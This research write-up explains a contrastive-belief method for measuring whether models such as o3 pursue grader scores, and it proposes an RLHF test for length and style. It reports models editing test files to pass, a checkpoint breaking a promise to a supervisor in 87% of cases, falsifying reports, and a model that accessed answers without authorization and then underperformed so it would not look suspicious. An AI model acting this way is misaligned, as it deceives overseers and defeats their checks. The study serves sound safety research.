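If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model with a fixed habit might use them in 60% of answers whichever documents it had read, so its gap would be zero. A model that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap, because it would use comprehensions less often when the grader scored them highly and users didn't like them.

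A gap of zero could also occur if a model cared equally about the grader and users, because their opposite preferences would cancel out. The gap measures the grader's influence relative to only one other party, so the researchers also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented EU law on coding style, which the model had little reason to care about. They also measured two other features, the choice between single and double quotation marks and the choice between two ways of handling errors.

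Training one copy only on documents about the grader would not be enough, because the copy might infer that users like comprehensions too. This kind of belief transfer spoiled the researchers' early experiments. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add in their shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, that the documents might just bring comprehensions to mind more often. In the contrastive test, each copy reads about as many documents favoring one style as the other, and the two sets of documents differ only in who prefers which style. Familiarity with comprehensions should therefore affect both copies alike, and a wish to please users would make the gap negative.

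To compare rates across tasks, Højmark and colleagues mostly convert them to log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. A rise from 91% to 99% is only 8 percentage points, but it is an increase of about 2.3 in log-odds, roughly the same as a rise from 30% to 80%.

### Models with known aims

The researchers checked whether the test works by trying it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party for all three. When the grader and users were in conflict, the version trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions.

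The test did less well with the user-pleasing version, whose average gap slightly favored the grader over users on three other sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version, not the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and the extra training moved it toward users on every set of tasks, though not always far enough to reverse that lean. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a small gap in the grader's favor can occur even in a model trained to please users.

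Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent check because they had learned through reinforcement learning. Redwood rewarded them for passing unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on their code, and both learned to edit the test files. The table gives the average grader gap on comprehensions against the three opponents, in percentage points.

| Model | Original | After Redwood's training |
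|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. The documents never mentioned editing test files, and a narrow habit of editing them would not make a model switch between comprehensions and loops. Training that rewarded one kind of exploit therefore seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to the grader in general.

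The original model's 33-point gap matters too, because OpenAI released that model and nobody had trained it to exploit tests for this experiment. The documents may account for some of the gap, since any model would lean toward the grader if the documents about graders happened to be more convincing than those about users. But that can't easily explain the increase from 33 to 86, because both versions read the same documents. Kimi's low numbers are harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's graders, which Kimi may not have treated as its own.

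### How the gap changed during o3's training

The main evidence about ordinary training comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

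Averaged over these tasks, the grader's advantage over users, leadership and EU law grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints were not just more responsive to whatever preferences they had read about.

The increase varied by task. It was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise to a supervisor, but uncertain on a set of ordinary programming exercises. On coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. The researchers don't know why. All the evidence about growth over training comes from this one run.

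Later checkpoints may have had larger gaps partly because they recalled the documents more readily. On ten of the task sets, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned an invented preference rose from about 1% at the earliest checkpoint to 11% at the latest. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, but this check used very little data, since it kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of those ten sets.

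When the checkpoints did recall the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader and hardly ever the other parties. A model that pursues scores would do this, but so might one that only associates programming with automatic grading. The researchers have proposed, but not yet run, a test that would help separate these explanations. It sets the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which is also closely connected with code. The gap also grew on many tasks built around ethical conflicts, which makes the association a less likely explanation, but the model was still writing code in those tasks.

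The o3 result is better evidence about motive than a reinforced habit of writing comprehensions would be. There is no sign that graders in the real training run preferred comprehensions to loops, and the two copies learned opposite preferences from the documents. A reinforced style habit would have produced similar rates of comprehensions in both copies.

### A promise kept for the grader

In another experiment, the documents for one copy of the model described a grader that rewards completing a task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, each copy had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

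The latest checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. For the earliest checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. In a second task, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again much larger for the late checkpoint.

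The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of these documents. One change in what the model believed about its grader and its developers' leadership nearly eliminated this behavior, though an observer could easily have taken it for a fixed habit, formed because training had rewarded completed tasks. A habit of writing long answers could also depend on beliefs that nobody has yet tried to change.

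The experiment makes the right belief unusually easy to apply, because the documents described situations much like the test, in which an obstacle blocks a task and an agent either secretly breaks a rule or admits failure. The documents also made honesty more prominent generally, which is probably why the early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set. Neither problem explains why the gap was so much larger for the late checkpoint.

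### Reasoning about reward

Some models also write about graders without having read any special documents. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI studied this behavior over the same part of o3's training. Metagaming here means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

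According to a monitor that read the model's reasoning, metagaming became more common on both capability and alignment tests. On the alignment tests, a kind the model hadn't trained on, statements that the task looked like such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples. Metagaming rose even on a task where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched more often for a grader in the files it could access.

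Metagaming doesn't show that a model follows the grader. The model might reason about a monitor and still do what the user asked, or it might misjudge what the grader rewards. A model could also act on a belief about its grader without writing about it.

In one toy environment, the user asks for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a late o3 checkpoint reasons that it should output an even number, ignores the request and returns 4. A habit of following users would have produced an odd number. But the prompt described what the grader rewarded, so the model could have treated that as a further instruction or as a clue to what the experimenters wanted.

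The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, and the prompt-based tests as a group were less consistent. Of five such tests, including the odd-number task, the early checkpoint followed the grader more often in two, the late checkpoint did in two, and they tied in one. When Højmark and colleagues stated opposite coding preferences in the prompt, both checkpoints leaned toward the grader in every version, but the size of that lean didn't grow consistently over training.

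GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, was even more sensitive to the wording. With the preferences in the user's message, its grader gaps were 19 and 40 points against two opponents. After the researchers added a short line hinting that the task had a hidden purpose, the gaps fell to −9 and −5. In some of its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict as a test and concluded that it should side with the user.

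These results weaken the inference from ordinary Haiku's near-zero score, since its test also relied on preferences stated in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues found that when models were not explicitly reminded to consider the stated preferences, they often ignored them and just did the coding task. Haiku may have similarly ignored the news article about reward models.

After o3's safety training, the change in metagaming varied by task. On a programming task that was impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. On the task about falsifying reports, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had merely stopped writing about oversight. In a test that gave the model a reason to answer questions badly on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

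Metagaming was very rare in ordinary use. OpenAI flagged and confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in sampled production traffic. Long, formatted answers are far more common than that, so explicit reasoning about graders can't accompany most of them. The monitor will have missed some cases, but it would have had to miss nearly all of them to change this conclusion. A policy could still respond to an expected score without writing about it.

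### Signs of awareness in internal activations

Anthropic has looked for this kind of silent awareness and published the results in system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's testing and behavior. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the model's activations. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled reinforcement-learning episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Early in its training, the model also speculated openly about what a grader would check and adjusted its output to match.

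Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers cases during training where the model was aware of a grader without saying so. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from the card in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was clearly reasoning about an evaluator, but a model that wanted the highest possible score would give up points only if it expected to lose more by being caught.

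Anthropic's June 2026 card covers two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Højmark and colleagues summarize it, Fable 5 internally represented easy-to-exploit environments differently from hard-to-exploit ones, and this difference grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the grader representation, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than awareness alone because it suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward. But suppressing an internal representation can also damage a model's general performance, so the drop in reward would need to be compared with the effect of suppressing an unrelated representation.

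According to a summary of the June card by the company Digital Applied (2026), in coding environments where the grader was at high risk of exploitation, about 24% of training episodes involved hidden awareness and 6% were actively exploitative. These environments are not typical of chat, and even there most of the reported awareness did not lead to an exploit.

A model may represent its grader while writing a long answer without that representation affecting the answer's length. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to suppress the representation while the model answers ordinary questions, and check whether its answers shorten more than when they suppress an unrelated representation.

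### From code graders to chat reward models

The o3 results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning only ever builds habits. But Højmark and colleagues measured choices about code and honesty, and the grader in their documents was a program that scores code. A chat model can't read its reward model's criteria the way a coding model can often read its tests.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, and a coding model in programming tasks. If so, their coding tests would underestimate how responsive a chat model is to its scorer in ordinary conversation.

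The grader gap also doesn't distinguish valuing scores as an end from valuing them as a means, and OpenAI says that metagaming may be hard to classify this way too. A large gap for length would rule out a pure habit, but the policy might still value scores only as a means to something else.

### A test for length, lists and hedging

Researchers could apply the contrastive method to style with few changes. They would train an instruction-following model with RLHF against a preference reward model, saving one checkpoint before this training, two during it and one at the end. The first checkpoint matters because RLHF can't have caused a gap that was already there.

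Four pairs of features would cover the main possibilities:

- long or short answers, divided at the starting model's median length for each question
- bulleted lists or ordinary paragraphs
- hedged or plain answers, on factual questions that the model gets right about half the time
- numbers written as words or as digits, a choice that the reward model should be indifferent to

The last pair is a comparison case. Training is unlikely to have built a habit around it, so it would show whether the policy follows the reward model when no strong habit interferes.

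The main comparison should be between the reward model's preferences and users' preferences. In one set of documents, reward models give higher scores to long answers while users prefer short ones, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. The documents would have to explain why a reward model trained on human choices disagrees with users, perhaps because the paid labelers had different tastes. A fictional publisher's style guide could serve as a third source of preferences, one the model has little reason to follow. Testing each of the three pairs of sources on four features in both directions requires 24 finetuned copies per checkpoint, or 96 for all four checkpoints.

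All the copies would answer the same everyday questions, which wouldn't specify a length or mention scoring. The table gives invented results for length at the final checkpoint, in the case where the reward model's scores run opposite to users' preferences. Suppose both copies wrote long answers 30% of the time before RLHF.

| Long answers if the reward model prefers them | Long answers if it prefers short ones | Gap | Most likely reading |
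|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | A habit, or equal concern for users and the reward model |
| 80% | 60% | 20 | Mostly a habit, with some influence from beliefs about the reward model |
| 95% | 10% | 85 | Length depends mainly on beliefs about the reward model |
| 20% | 85% | −65 | The policy follows users |

The style guide would help resolve the ambiguity in the first row. If the policy valued users and the reward model equally, it should follow the reward model over the style guide. If length were only a habit, the gap should be zero with the style guide too.

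The second row could easily be the actual result, and the average of the two rates would then be as informative as the gap between them. In that row, the average rises from 30% to 70% during RLHF, while the gap rises from 0 to 20 points. Beliefs about the reward model would have some effect, but even the copy that thought short answers scored better would write long ones twice as often as before training. Habit would be the simplest explanation for most of the increase in long answers.

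A zero would be weak evidence unless the copies had learned the invented preferences and could recall them while answering. Direct questions can check whether the copies learned them, but the answers can mislead when the policy favors one party. After contrastive training, the version of gpt-oss-120b that tried to please OpenAI's leadership correctly reported EU law's preference only 27% of the time. It reached 100% after training on the EU documents alone, so the competing documents had interfered with a belief it could otherwise learn. The researchers should also run the test on an RM-sycophant to confirm that the test can detect when a model pursues scores in chat answers.

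Small gaps would need repeated training runs to confirm. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one of their finetunes five times, the rate of comprehensions varied by 4 to 6 points, so a single gap of 5 points would be very weak evidence. Fully independent runs would probably vary more, because any two of those five runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

If the gap for length were large, a further set of documents could help show whether the policy values high scores in themselves or seeks them to protect some other goal. In these documents, the developer still scores conversations but has permanently stopped using the scores to train, select or restrict its models. The gap should shrink if the policy was protecting another goal, because it would no longer have a reason to follow the reward model. A policy that valued the scores themselves should keep writing whatever it believed would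 score well.
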